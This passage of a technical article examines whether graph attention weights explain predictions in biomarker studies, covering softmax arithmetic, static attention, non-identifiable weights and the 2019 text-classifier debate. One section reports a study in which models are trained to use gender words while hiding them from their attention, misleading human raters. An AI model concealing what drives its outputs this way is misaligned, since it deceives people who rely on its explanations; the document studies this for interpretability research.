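Some features of an attention-derived ranking come from the network's arithmetic and would appear whatever disease the researchers studied. Graphs small enough to calculate by hand show how this happens.

### Every node gives out the same total

The softmax divides a total of 1 among a node's neighbours, so the meaning of a coefficient depends on how many neighbours there are. A coefficient of 0.25 is average for a gene with four neighbours and 25 times the average for a gene with 100. The softmax also discards the overall level of the raw scores. Two neighbours with raw scores of 5 get 0.5 each, and so do two neighbours with raw scores of −5. The coefficients therefore sum to 1 whether all of a gene's neighbours are relevant to the disease or none are.

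A star graph with one hub connected to four leaves shows the effect on rankings. As in the original GAT, each node also counts as its own neighbour. Suppose every node gives equal weight to all its neighbours. The hub has five neighbours, including itself, and gives each a weight of 0.2. Each leaf has two, itself and the hub, and gives each a weight of 0.5.

A coefficient is "outgoing" for the node that sends the message and "incoming" for the node that receives it. Summing the outgoing coefficients, as Teji and colleagues did to score genes for Alzheimer's disease, ranks the hub first, while averaging the incoming ones ranks the leaves first.

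| Score under uniform attention | Hub | Each leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of outgoing coefficients | 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.2 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Mean of incoming coefficients | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sum of outgoing coefficients, each multiplied by the receiver's number of neighbours | 5 | 2 |
| Mean of the same products | 1 | 1 |

The first two formulas produce clear and opposite rankings in this example, even though the network has learned nothing. The mean of a node's incoming coefficients is always 1 divided by its number of neighbours, so training cannot change it. Training can change the outgoing sum, but the sum starts from a baseline that is higher for nodes with many neighbours, especially neighbours that have few other connections. That baseline equals one step of the random walk behind PageRank, which Teji and colleagues used as a comparison. The outgoing sums that uniform attention gives on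 the same graph would be a closer comparison for their ranking.

The last row of the table removes the baseline using the degree correction from the asthma study by Jeong and colleagues. Under uniform attention every product is 1, so the mean is the same for all nodes. Summing the products instead makes the result depend on degree again.

### How uneven trained attention is

The star matters more because training often leaves the coefficients close to uniform. Shanthamallu, Thiagarajan and Spanias (2018), in *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks*, trained GATs on Cora and Citeseer, two standard test graphs in which the nodes are scientific papers and the edges are citations. For most papers, the coefficients were almost equal. This was especially common for papers with few neighbours, but the well-connected papers they plotted also had nearly uniform coefficients.

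To measure how far attention was from uniform across a whole graph, they added up the absolute differences between each node's coefficients and uniform ones, and divided by the node's degree. The division makes the measure hard to interpret, so the plots of individual nodes are better evidence. A node with 100 neighbours and all its attention on one of them would score 0.02. A node with four neighbours and coefficients of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 would score 0.05, although its attention is much closer to uniform.

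Shanthamallu and colleagues were concerned that, under uniform attention, nodes with many connections influence many others regardless of their content. To test this, they picked up to 60 papers in Cora, deleted their real citations and gave each paper 100 random ones. A modified GAT meant to discourage uniform attention classified papers more accurately on these corrupted graphs than the standard GAT did. The biological counterpart would be a gene with many spurious recorded interactions.

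Their modification also shows how easy it is to overlook that the total is fixed. It adds two penalties to the training objective. As printed, the first averages the total attention that each node gives out, which is always 1. The second counts nonzero coefficients, but a softmax never produces a zero, so training cannot change the count. Neither penalty could affect what the network learns, so the software presumably computes something other than the printed formulas.

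Later measurements on citation graphs mostly agree. *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood* (Kim and Oh, 2022) compared trained attention with an ideal that gives weight only to neighbours of the same class. On citation graphs, the original GAT was about as far from this ideal as uniform attention was. *Heterophily-Aware Graph Attention Network* (2023) reports that both GAT and GATv2 weight neighbours almost equally. *Even Sparser Graph Transformers* (2024), which studied a related type of network, found that attention was smoothest in the first layer and sharper in later ones, though still not very sharp. The paper suggests this is probably because the neighbours are about equally informative. That is plausible for Cora, where about 80% of citations connect papers on the same topic, so equal weights are reasonable.

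Attention is more uneven on some other graphs. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (2026) measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a few weights make up nearly the whole total. In the first layer, it was between 0.34 and 0.40 on Cora for all six methods tested, including GAT and GATv2. On Wisconsin, a graph of web pages in which most links connect pages of different types, it was 0.52 to 0.54 for GAT and GATv2. These values probably overstate how selective the networks are. If the calculation pools the coefficients of all nodes, as the description suggests, differences in degree alone raise the Gini coefficient above zero. For the 13 coefficients of the star, it is 0.18 even when attention is uniform.

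Accuracy figures also suggest that attention is closer to uniform on some graphs than on others. On the citation graphs Cora and Citeseer, Veličković and colleagues improved on a graph network without attention by only about 1.5 percentage points. On their protein networks, as noted earlier, learned weights clearly outperformed equal ones, so the two probably differed in a way that mattered. Results from citation graphs therefore do not establish that attention is near-uniform in a gene or brain network. Researchers who publish a ranking based on attention would have to measure how uniform the weights are in their own model.

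### One ranking shared by all nodes

Even when the coefficients are far from equal, the original GAT formula restricts the order they can take. Brody and colleagues proved this by splitting the vector $a$ into a half $a_1$ that multiplies the node's own features and a half $a_2$ that multiplies the neighbour's. The raw score becomes

$$e_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}(t_i + s_j), \qquad t_i = a_1^{T} W h_i, \qquad s_j = a_2^{T} W h_j$$

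Only $s_j$ differs between the neighbours of node $i$, and it does not depend on $i$. LeakyReLU and the softmax both preserve order, so the neighbour with the largest $s_j$ gets the largest coefficient. In each attention head, all nodes therefore rank their shared neighbours in the same order. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

The genes B, C and D from the earlier example have $s_j$ values of 2, 1 and −1. Suppose two more genes, E and F, have the same three neighbours as gene A but different features of their own.

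| Gene | $t_i$ | Coefficient for B | Coefficient for C | Coefficient for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.255 | 0.052 |
| E | −2 | 0.422 | 0.346 | 0.232 |
| F | 3 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |

The order is the same in every row, and only the sharpness changes. For gene F, all the sums $t_i + s_j$ are positive, so LeakyReLU does not change them. The term $t_i$ then adds the same amount to every score, and the softmax cancels it. For gene E, none of the sums is positive, so LeakyReLU shrinks the differences between them to a fifth of their size and the coefficients move closer together. A node's own features can only shift its attention between these sharper and flatter versions of the same ranking.

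This matters most for studies that report connections. If a single-head GAT gives gene B the largest coefficient among gene A's neighbours, this is not evidence of a special relationship between the two, because B would rank first for every gene with the same neighbours. Although the coefficient is assigned to an edge, its rank within the neighbourhood reflects a score for gene B alone. In studies with one graph per patient, the features and hence the ranking can differ between patients, but all nodes in one patient's graph share the same ranking.

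Averaging over heads can hide the restriction. In the earlier example, the second head, with $a = (0.5,\ -1)$, reverses the first head's ranking. For gene A, the average over both heads was 0.41 for B and 0.39 for D. For gene E, it is 0.335 for B and 0.341 for D, which puts D first. Each head ranks B and D in the same order for both genes, and the order of the averages changes only because the sharpness of the heads' coefficients differs between the genes.

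GATv2 removes the restriction by changing the order of operations:

$$e_{ij} = a^{T}\,\text{LeakyReLU}\left(W\,[\,h_i \,\|\, h_j\,]\right)$$

The nonlinear function now acts on several combinations of the two nodes' features before $a$ adds them up, so the score no longer splits into a part for each node. Suppose each gene has one feature, its activity, and $W$ computes the two differences $h_i - h_j$ and $h_j - h_i$. With $a = (-1,\ -1)$, the raw score is $-0.8\,|h_i - h_j|$, which is highest for the most similar neighbour. If a gene with activity 1 has two neighbours, with activities 1 and 4, it gives them weights of 0.92 and 0.08. A gene with activity 4 and the same neighbours gives them 0.08 and 0.92. No single GAT head can produce both preferences. Brody and colleagues proved that GATv2 can in principle learn to pick out any chosen neighbour for each node.

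"How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?" tested the difference between GAT and GATv2 with an artificial lookup task. Each graph has $k$ "key" nodes, which carry a letter and a number, and $k$ "query" nodes, which carry only a letter. Every query connects to every key, and the network must predict each query's number by finding the key with the same letter. The letters and numbers are paired differently in each graph, so the network cannot memorise the pairs. A GAT with one head could not fit even the training data for any $k$. In one example with ten keys, all ten queries had most of their attention weight on the same key. With eight heads, GAT fitted the training data but did poorly on new graphs. GATv2 reached 100% accuracy on both with a single head, even with 100 keys.

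Brody and colleagues also tested the effect of false connections, which are a problem in biological networks. They added random edges to two large graphs of scientific publications and retrained GAT and GATv2 on them. Accuracy fell for both, but less for GATv2. They suggest that GAT cannot tell a false edge from a real one because it scores the two ends separately.

On a benchmark graph of proteins with an average of 597 connections each, eight-head GATv2 reached an AUROC of 0.795, compared with 0.786 for eight-head GAT and 0.777 for a method without attention. These experiments measure accuracy, not whether GATv2's coefficients are better explanations.

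Brody and colleagues say that GAT's static attention is sufficient if a problem has one global ranking of influential nodes, and a list of disease genes is a ranking of that kind. But $s_j$ is a score from one layer and one head that helps the network make its predictions. Separate evidence is needed to show that it also ranks genes by their relevance to a disease.

### The size and direction of the message

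Each term of the weighted sum is the coefficient multiplied by the message $W h_j$, the neighbour's transformed features. A neighbour with a coefficient of 0.6 and a message of 0.1 adds 0.06 to the output, while one with a coefficient of 0.1 and a message of 3 adds 0.3. Ranking these neighbours by attention puts the smaller contribution first. Contributions can also cancel, as when two neighbours both have coefficients of 0.4 but their messages are 2 and −2.

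The clearest measurements come from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their attention layers also take weighted averages, and in models such as BERT every word can attend to every other word, as if the text were a densely connected graph. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT and compared each weight with the length of the vector it multiplies. The lengths varied by about 22% around their mean in a typical attention head, and in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

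The largest attention weights often multiplied the shortest vectors. BERT's input format puts a separator marker at the end of each passage, and earlier researchers had noticed that this marker receives a lot of attention. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the marker's weights and the lengths of its vectors, so it contributed little to the output. BERT also seems to limit the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank correlated strongly with vector length (0.75) and hardly at all with attention weight (0.06).

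For ordinary words, attention weight and message length were almost unrelated (−0.06), so the weights are not systematically misleading for most of the text. The problem is greatest for the items with the most attention, which are the ones a biomarker study would report. Genes and brain regions may not behave like punctuation, but researchers can check by multiplying each coefficient by the length of its message, which requires no retraining.

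Multiplying by length still ignores what later parts of the network do with the message. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyzed this for a text classifier with a single attention layer. A linear readout turns the layer's output into a score, and the classifier labels a review positive if the score is above zero. They compared the attention weights with two post-hoc explanation methods, which researchers apply after a model is trained.

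One is the gradient, which measures how the score responds to a tiny change in a word's input features. For a single head, the gradient for word $t$ is

$$\nabla_{t} f = \alpha_t \left[\, W_v^{T} W_\ell^{T} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_\ell\,(v_t - \bar{v})\, W_k^{T} q \,\right]$$

Here $v_t$ is the word's message and $\bar{v}$ is the weighted average of all messages. The matrix $W_v$ produces the messages, and $W_\ell$ is the readout. The matrix $W_k$ and the vector $q$ produce the raw scores, and $d$ is the number of entries in $q$. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the message while the weights stay fixed, and the second is the effect of the change on the weights.

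The attention weight multiplies the whole expression, so in this model a word with almost no attention has almost no gradient. This helps to explain why attention and gradients often correlate. But the expression in brackets differs between words and can be negative. Because attention weights are never negative, they cannot distinguish evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it.

The other explanation is LIME, which deletes random sets of words, records how the score changes and fits a simple linear model to the results. For long texts without repeated words, Lopardo and colleagues derived an approximation for the importance that LIME gives to a word:

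$$\beta_t \approx \frac{3}{2}\, W_\ell \left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{0,t}\, v_{0,t}\right)$$

The subscript 0 marks the placeholder that LIME puts in place of the deleted word. If the readout multiplies a word's message by zero, it contributes nothing, however large its attention weight. If the word's weighted message is the same as the placeholder's, the word's importance is also close to zero.

The same arithmetic applies to a graph network that ends in a linear readout. A neighbour with a coefficient of 0.6 and a message of 2 contributes 1.2 to the attention layer's output. If the readout multiplies this by −1, the neighbour with the most attention is evidence that the person is healthy.

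Lopardo and colleagues conclude that post-hoc methods reveal more than attention weights do, but they note that these methods also have faults and that different ways of summarising the same gradient can contradict each other. The formulas cover only one attention layer with no nonlinear step after it, so they do not apply directly to a GAT with several layers. This limitation does little to support attention as an explanation, because extra layers only add more steps between the weights and the prediction.

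### Different weights, same output

Suppose a gene has three neighbours whose messages are their expression values, 1, 2 and 3. Weights of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) give an average of 2, and so do weights of (1/2, 0, 1/2). The first set makes the middle gene as important as the others and the second makes it irrelevant, but the rest of the network receives the same number. Any weights of the form $(w,\ 1 - 2w,\ w)$ give 2, so the middle gene's weight could be anything from 0 to 1. A softmax never produces exactly 0, but it can get arbitrarily close.

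Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, give the general condition. Let $\alpha$ be a node's list of weights and $T$ the matrix whose rows are its neighbours' messages. The output is $\alpha T$. It stays the same if we add a list of changes $\delta$ that satisfies

$$\delta\, T = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The second equation keeps the total at 1. Softmax weights are all positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive. With $n$ neighbours and messages of $m$ numbers each, there are $n$ unknowns and at most $m + 1$ equations, so there are infinitely many alternative sets of weights whenever $n > m + 1$. The example has three neighbours and one number per message, which leaves one free direction. On the protein benchmark, a node with the average of 597 neighbours and messages of 64 numbers would have at least 532 free directions. If a node has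 few neighbours and their messages are different enough, the weights are unique.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and interpreting only the rest, which they call effective attention. In BERT, where each head's messages have 64 numbers, effective attention equals ordinary attention for passages of up to 64 words or word pieces. Beyond that length, the two become less correlated as passages get longer. The heavy attention to the separator marker in BERT's middle layers disappears in effective attention.

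Effective attention can be negative, however, and need not add up to 1. For the three genes above it is (0.14, 0.29, 0.43), whichever of the equivalent sets of weights the network used. These numbers are proportional to the expression values, so here the correction replaces the attention ranking with a ranking by expression. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defines another correction whose results are unique and still add up to 1. Any fixed rule for choosing among equivalent sets would also give unique weights, so uniqueness alone does not make them a better explanation.

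A good reply to the whole argument is that a trained network computes its weights from the features, so they cannot take arbitrary values. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts an alternative set of weights only if the attention head could have computed it. In the three-gene example, this requirement leaves only one possible set of weights for the original GAT. With one feature per gene and a fixed message, static attention can only rise with expression, fall with expression or stay equal. Rising weights give an average above 2 and falling weights give one below 2, so only equal weights produce exactly 2.

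GATv2 is more flexible, which lets it fit more complex relationships but also makes its weights harder to determine. If the receiving gene has an expression value of 2, a score that grows with the difference between a node and its neighbour gives the outer two genes equal weights and the middle gene a smaller one. Making the score steeper brings the weights arbitrarily close to (1/2, 0, 1/2) without changing the output.

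Even then, the example concerns a single node. One set of learned parameters produces the weights for every node in every patient, so an alternative set would have to leave all the relevant outputs unchanged at once. The algebra shows that a layer's output does not determine its weights, but not that a trained GAT could easily have had very different ones. Researchers have searched for such alternatives in trained text models, and finding out whether they exist in a particular medical model would also require testing.

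### When the weights cancel

In some networks the weights have no effect at all. A GAT layer is supposed to add up the neighbours' features, $W h_j$. If the software uses the node's own features $W h_i$ in their place, every term in the sum contains the same vector and the coefficients drop out:

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W h_i = W h_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = W h_i$$

*GRAPE* (Khanbayov, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a chest X-ray classifier whose last stage is a two-layer graph attention network. Its nodes are findings such as active tuberculosis, and its edges connect findings that tend to occur together. The paper reports that in the tested version, each node aggregates its own transformed features instead of its neighbors'. Because each node's attention weights add up to 1, the trained network's output depends on neither the weights nor the graph, as long as every node has at least one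 incoming edge. The graph could affect training only through dropout, which randomly removes some of the weights so that they no longer add up to 1.

A direct test confirmed this. Khanbayov and colleagues rebuilt the graph from training data with a different mix of diseases, which added 12 edges and removed two. When they put the new graph into the trained model, its F1 score stayed at 0.6002.

An increase in accuracy after adding an attention layer is weak evidence that the attention weights contributed. On a tuberculosis dataset, the same model with its graph attention stage had an F1 score of 0.866, compared with 0.728 for an earlier design with a linear readout, but the improvement came from adding a nonlinear stage. In a single run, an ordinary neural network of similar size with no graph achieved about 69% of the gain over a linear readout, and Khanbayov and colleagues attribute the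 rest to other differences between the two designs.

Deleting edges could also have been misleading. When Khanbayov and colleagues removed the edge from active tuberculosis to itself and continued training, the F1 score fell by 6.5 percentage points. This was the node's only incoming edge, so without it the node had no inputs to sum and contributed nothing. Removing the only edge between two different findings lowered the F1 score by 0.25 points.

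The weights can also have almost no effect in a correctly programmed GAT. If a node's neighbours all send the same message, their weighted average is that message, whatever the weights. If the messages all lie between 0.99 and 1.01, no choice of weights can move the output outside that range. Kim and Oh cite earlier work showing that the features of connected nodes converge to the same value in a deep GAT. Coefficients from the later layers of a deep network, such as the seven-layer autism classifier of Kelly and colleagues, may therefore have little effect on its output even when they differ widely from one another.

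## The experiments on text models that began the dispute

In 2019, language researchers began testing whether a trained network could have had very different attention weights and still made the same predictions. They used text classifiers far simpler than current language models, but researchers still cite these experiments when they argue about attention, including in graph networks.

Most of the classifiers share a design. An encoder turns each word $t$ of a text into a list of numbers $h_t$. An attention layer gives the words weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to 1, and an output layer turns the weighted sum into a probability:

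$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is learned, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The usual encoder was a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the text word by word in both directions and carries information along, so the numbers for a word also reflect the words around it.

### Comparing and replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, and changing it should change the prediction. They trained models on film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and several other kinds of text.

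They compared attention with the gradient, calculated with the attention weights held fixed, and with the leave-one-out score, which is how much the output changes when a word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. A τ of 0.4 means that about 70% of word pairs are in the same order in both rankings. Where the two classes in a task differ, the table shows both values.

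| Task | Attention and gradient, LSTM encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM encoder | Attention and gradient, no mixing between words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| Single sentences from film reviews (SST) | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.27, 0.32 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.41, 0.45 | 0.75 |
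| Acute or chronic anaemia | 0.47, 0.46 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.77 |

The last column is for a model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Agreement is much higher there, which suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the LSTM mixes information from different words.

However, the low correlations may exaggerate the disagreement. Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, and most of the about 2,000 words in a discharge summary must have weights close to zero. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023), who were on opposite sides of the dispute, acknowledge in their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* that these many small weights can artificially lower the correlation.

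Jain and Wallace then kept the trained models and replaced only the weights. In one negative film review, much of the attention was on the word "waste", and the predicted probability that the review was positive was 0.01. Shuffling the weights among the words changed this by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. In simplified form, the search was

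$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\tilde{y} - \hat{y}| \le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that give weight to no word in common. For many texts, the search got close to this maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

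This limit is easier to meet when the model is confident. A predicted probability of 0.01 can fall by at most 0.01, however negative the underlying score becomes. The diabetes task was an exception to the general result. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the summary were decisive.

### Erasing what received attention

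Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention correctly ranks the inputs to the attention layer by importance, regardless of how the encoder had produced them. They set an input's weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The texts were questions on ten topics and reviews with five or ten possible ratings.

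In their main model, the final attention layer assigns weights to whole sentences. Removing the sentence with the most attention usually had a larger effect than removing a random one. In about 8% to 12% of texts, the predicted class changed when the sentence with the most attention was removed but not when the random one was. The reverse happened in 1% to 3% of texts, and in 84% to 90% neither removal changed the class. One likely reason is that texts repeat information. A question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences.

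Serrano and Smith also removed items in ranked order until the model's predicted class changed. A better ranking should need fewer removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by gradient, which measures how the model's confidence in its predicted class responds to each attention weight. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Part of this advantage probably comes from the gradient's sign, which puts items that support the prediction first.

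In models without an encoder, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Attention was therefore more interpretable in these models, but they were 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than those with a recurrent encoder.

### A reply with four tests

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had let the attention weights vary freely, although a trained layer computes them. For an average film review of 179 words, their search could adjust one weight per word to reproduce a single output, and it started afresh for each review. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four other tests, using the same data and the same kind of LSTM.

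Wiegreffe and Pinter first fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the models. This hardly lowered the F1 scores on the two news tasks (0.960 instead of 0.964, and 0.934 instead of 0.942). In their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", so these tasks could not settle whether attention explains a model's predictions. The scores dropped more on the medical tasks.

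Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights normally vary. The weights varied little for the single sentences, but for patients without diabetes they varied so much that the very different weights Jain and Wallace found were less surprising. This may not defend attention, though, because if the weights depend on the random start, a single training run is weak evidence about which words matter.

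For the third test, they trained a simple network that processes each word separately and gave it fixed weights from elsewhere. If the LSTM's weights identify informative words, they should help this network too. The fourth test was to train a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions with different attention. For each text, it minimises

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

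With two classes, TVD is the absolute difference between the two models' predicted probabilities. KL measures how far apart their attention weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes those weights apart. Training has to find one set of parameters that works for all texts, which the earlier search did not require.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film reviews | Single sentences |
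|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Adversary (λ = 0.001) | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.815 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
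| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

The result is clearest for the film reviews. The adversary classified them as well as the original model, but the simple network did much worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Ordinary training had therefore produced weights that carried useful information, which the adversary's weights lacked. The diabetes result is harder to interpret because the adversary had become less accurate. For anaemia, the simple network did as well with the adversary's weights as with the LSTM's.

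This test is closer to what biomarker researchers want to know than most of the others, because it measures whether the highlighted items are informative about the label. It does not establish that the LSTM's predictions depend on those items. The result can also mislead, because the LSTM computes its weights from the whole text. If it detects that a review is negative and gives negative words more weight, the weights transmit that information to the simple network.

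Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed part of the original criticism. Using smaller values of $\lambda$ for each task, they found adversarial models that matched the original F1 scores but whose attention weights differed from the original weights by a JSD of 0.4 to 0.5. For models trained only to imitate the predictions, the difference was 0.04 to 0.10. Accurate models with quite different attention therefore exist, but they are harder to find than the text-by-text search had suggested.

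### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the training objective,

$$-\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{t \in I} \alpha_t\right)$$

where $I$ is the set of words to hide. The penalty grows as these words receive more attention.

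In one task, the models had to distinguish surgeons from other physicians using their biographies. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data, so that words such as "she" and "Mr" helped predict the occupation.

| Model | Accuracy without gender words | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy with penalty | Attention on gender words, normal training | Attention on gender words with penalty |
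|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No encoder | 93.8% | 96.3% | 96.2% | 51.4% | 1.3% |
| LSTM | 93.3% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 50.3% | below 0.01% |
| BERT (average over heads) | 95.0% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 13.9% | below 0.001% |

The models' accuracy stayed above the level they reached without gender words, so they were still using those words. Keeping attention off words sometimes lowered accuracy. When the models had to judge a film review while giving the review itself no attention, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, although BERT kept nearly all of its accuracy.

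The models used the low-attention words in different ways. In a related task, pronouns alone determined the correct answer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, the LSTM still got more than 99% of cases right, because its encoder had already copied the information to neighbouring words. The model without an encoder fell to about 50%, because it had relied on the small remaining weights and compensated with longer vectors for the pronouns. Multiplying each weight by the length of its message, as described earlier, could reveal the use of pronouns in the model without an encoder but not in the LSTM.

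Three graduate students then looked at 50 predictions from each of three LSTM models, with words highlighted according to attention. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions from the model with normal attention and 0% of those from the model with hidden attention, although that model relied on gender too. They still rated its highlights as fairly trustworthy, at 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 3.00 for the normal ones. The third model, an adversary of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter built, scored 1.00, mostly because its attention was concentrated on a single uninformative word.

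This shows that low attention to an item is poor evidence that a model does not use it. For example, a study could not use low attention to rule out that its network relies on patients' sex. It does not show that ordinary attention is deceptive, because biomarker researchers have no reason to add such a penalty.

### Which objections survived

The two sides disagreed partly because they used "explanation" differently. Jain and Wallace meant a faithful account of which inputs are responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter pointed out that some researchers also count a merely plausible account as an explanation. Under that definition, the existence of other weights doesn't count against attention, because attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". They accepted that the objection is fair when the explanation has to be faithful. A biomarker study needs more than plausibility.

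Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing. As Jain and Wallace wrote, gradients are not a ground truth either, so low agreement does not show which measure is wrong. The erasure results are harder to dismiss because erasure measures effects on the model directly. The claim that alternative weights are easy to find holds in a weaker form, since whole models with different attention exist for some tasks.

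Jain also replied that even if several explanations of a prediction are valid, a researcher still needs to know whether attention picks out the one the model used. This point remains unanswered. By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTM models can be a faithful explanation under certain conditions, depending on the dataset and the model.

### What later work added

In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the research that followed. Much of it was about why attention fails as an explanation. Tutek and Šnajder found that all words in an LSTM classifier have roughly the same influence on the prediction, and that attention became more faithful when training kept each word's encoding close to the original word. Bai and colleagues found that attention can land on uninformative words because the weights carry information about the label, the same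 loophole as in the test with the simple network.

The survey also describes work by Vashishth and colleagues, who argued that attention in a single-text classifier acts as a gate that scales each word up or down. They argued that this does not hold for self-attention, where each word has its own set of weights for the others. The original GAT, with its static attention, falls between these two cases.

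An obvious fix is to make attention sparse, so that only a few items get substantial weight, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) used tasks where only one segment of the input determines the answer. They found that trained models can be accurate even when most of their attention is on the wrong segment, and that methods encouraging sparsity helped. Meister and colleagues, whom the survey also covers, found that sparsity generally lowered the agreement between attention and other explanation methods. Pandey and Vashisht's result is more informative because the correct segment was known. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites a more basic objection by Bastings and Filippova, who asked why researchers should try to make attention faithful when methods designed to measure importance already exist.

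Recent studies tend to treat attention as a clue that needs a separate test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to highlight sentences in a legal case, then removes the highest-ranked ones to see whether the predicted statutes change. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. In the most difficult cases, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. Average attention did not explain the failures, though averaging over attention heads could hide differences in individual heads.

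Jain and Wiegreffe say that attention is no longer very useful for explaining single predictions on current tasks, though it remains important for studying how current language models work in general. They calculate that a model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer produces about 160,000 attention patterns for an input of 100 words or word pieces.

Graph researchers have also drawn on the dispute. In *Concept Graph Convolutions*, Magister and Liò (2026) conclude that it is unresolved and that attention needs careful handling. They designed a graph layer with a single head and static attention, because one ranking shared by all nodes is easier to interpret. The layer's attention weights still need to be tested for faithfulness.

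### From sentences to graphs

The text classifiers of 2019 mostly had one set of attention weights per sentence or document, whereas a GAT has one for every node, head and layer. The autism classifier of Kelly and colleagues, with 116 regions, eight heads and seven layers, has 6,496 sets of weights per person. A biomarker ranking combines these sets into one list, and none of the text experiments tested such a list. The weights can also be changed in fewer ways for a gene with few neighbours than for a 179-word review, although densely connected brain graphs are closer to the review.

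The finding that probably matters most for graphs is that attention is less reliable when the inputs are already mixed. In a GAT, only the first layer can have unmixed inputs, and its output passes through all the later layers before the prediction. The text experiments tested attention just before the output, and only a single-layer GAT can combine that position with unmixed inputs. Information can also travel indirectly, as it did in the LSTM that hid pronouns. If gene A gives almost no weight to gene B, but both are connected to gene C, information from B can still reach A through C in two layers.

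In many brain studies, even the first layer's inputs for each region contain information about other regions. Chan and colleagues found that 58.9% of the studies they reviewed describe each region by its connection profile, meaning its correlations with all other regions. The network can therefore still use the correlation between two regions as a feature when their attention coefficient is low, or even when the edge between them is removed.

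Medical samples are also much smaller than the text datasets. The diabetes classifier was trained on 7,734 discharge summaries, and Serrano and Smith used between about 122,000 and 3 million texts per dataset for training and development. The ABIDE collection has 1,035 people, and the asthma study by Jeong and colleagues had 300. A graph of 116 brain regions has 6,670 possible connections, about six for every person in ABIDE, so many different sets of weights may fit the training data equally well.

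Small samples also make the tests from the dispute less conclusive. Learned weights are easy to compare with equal weights in a GAT, as Veličković and colleagues did for their protein networks. In the anaemia task, learned and equal weights differed by about four points in F1 on 1,262 patients. If a study of 300 patients sets aside 60 for testing, a four-point difference in accuracy means two or three more patients classified correctly, which could easily be chance.

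## Tests on graphs where the right answer is known

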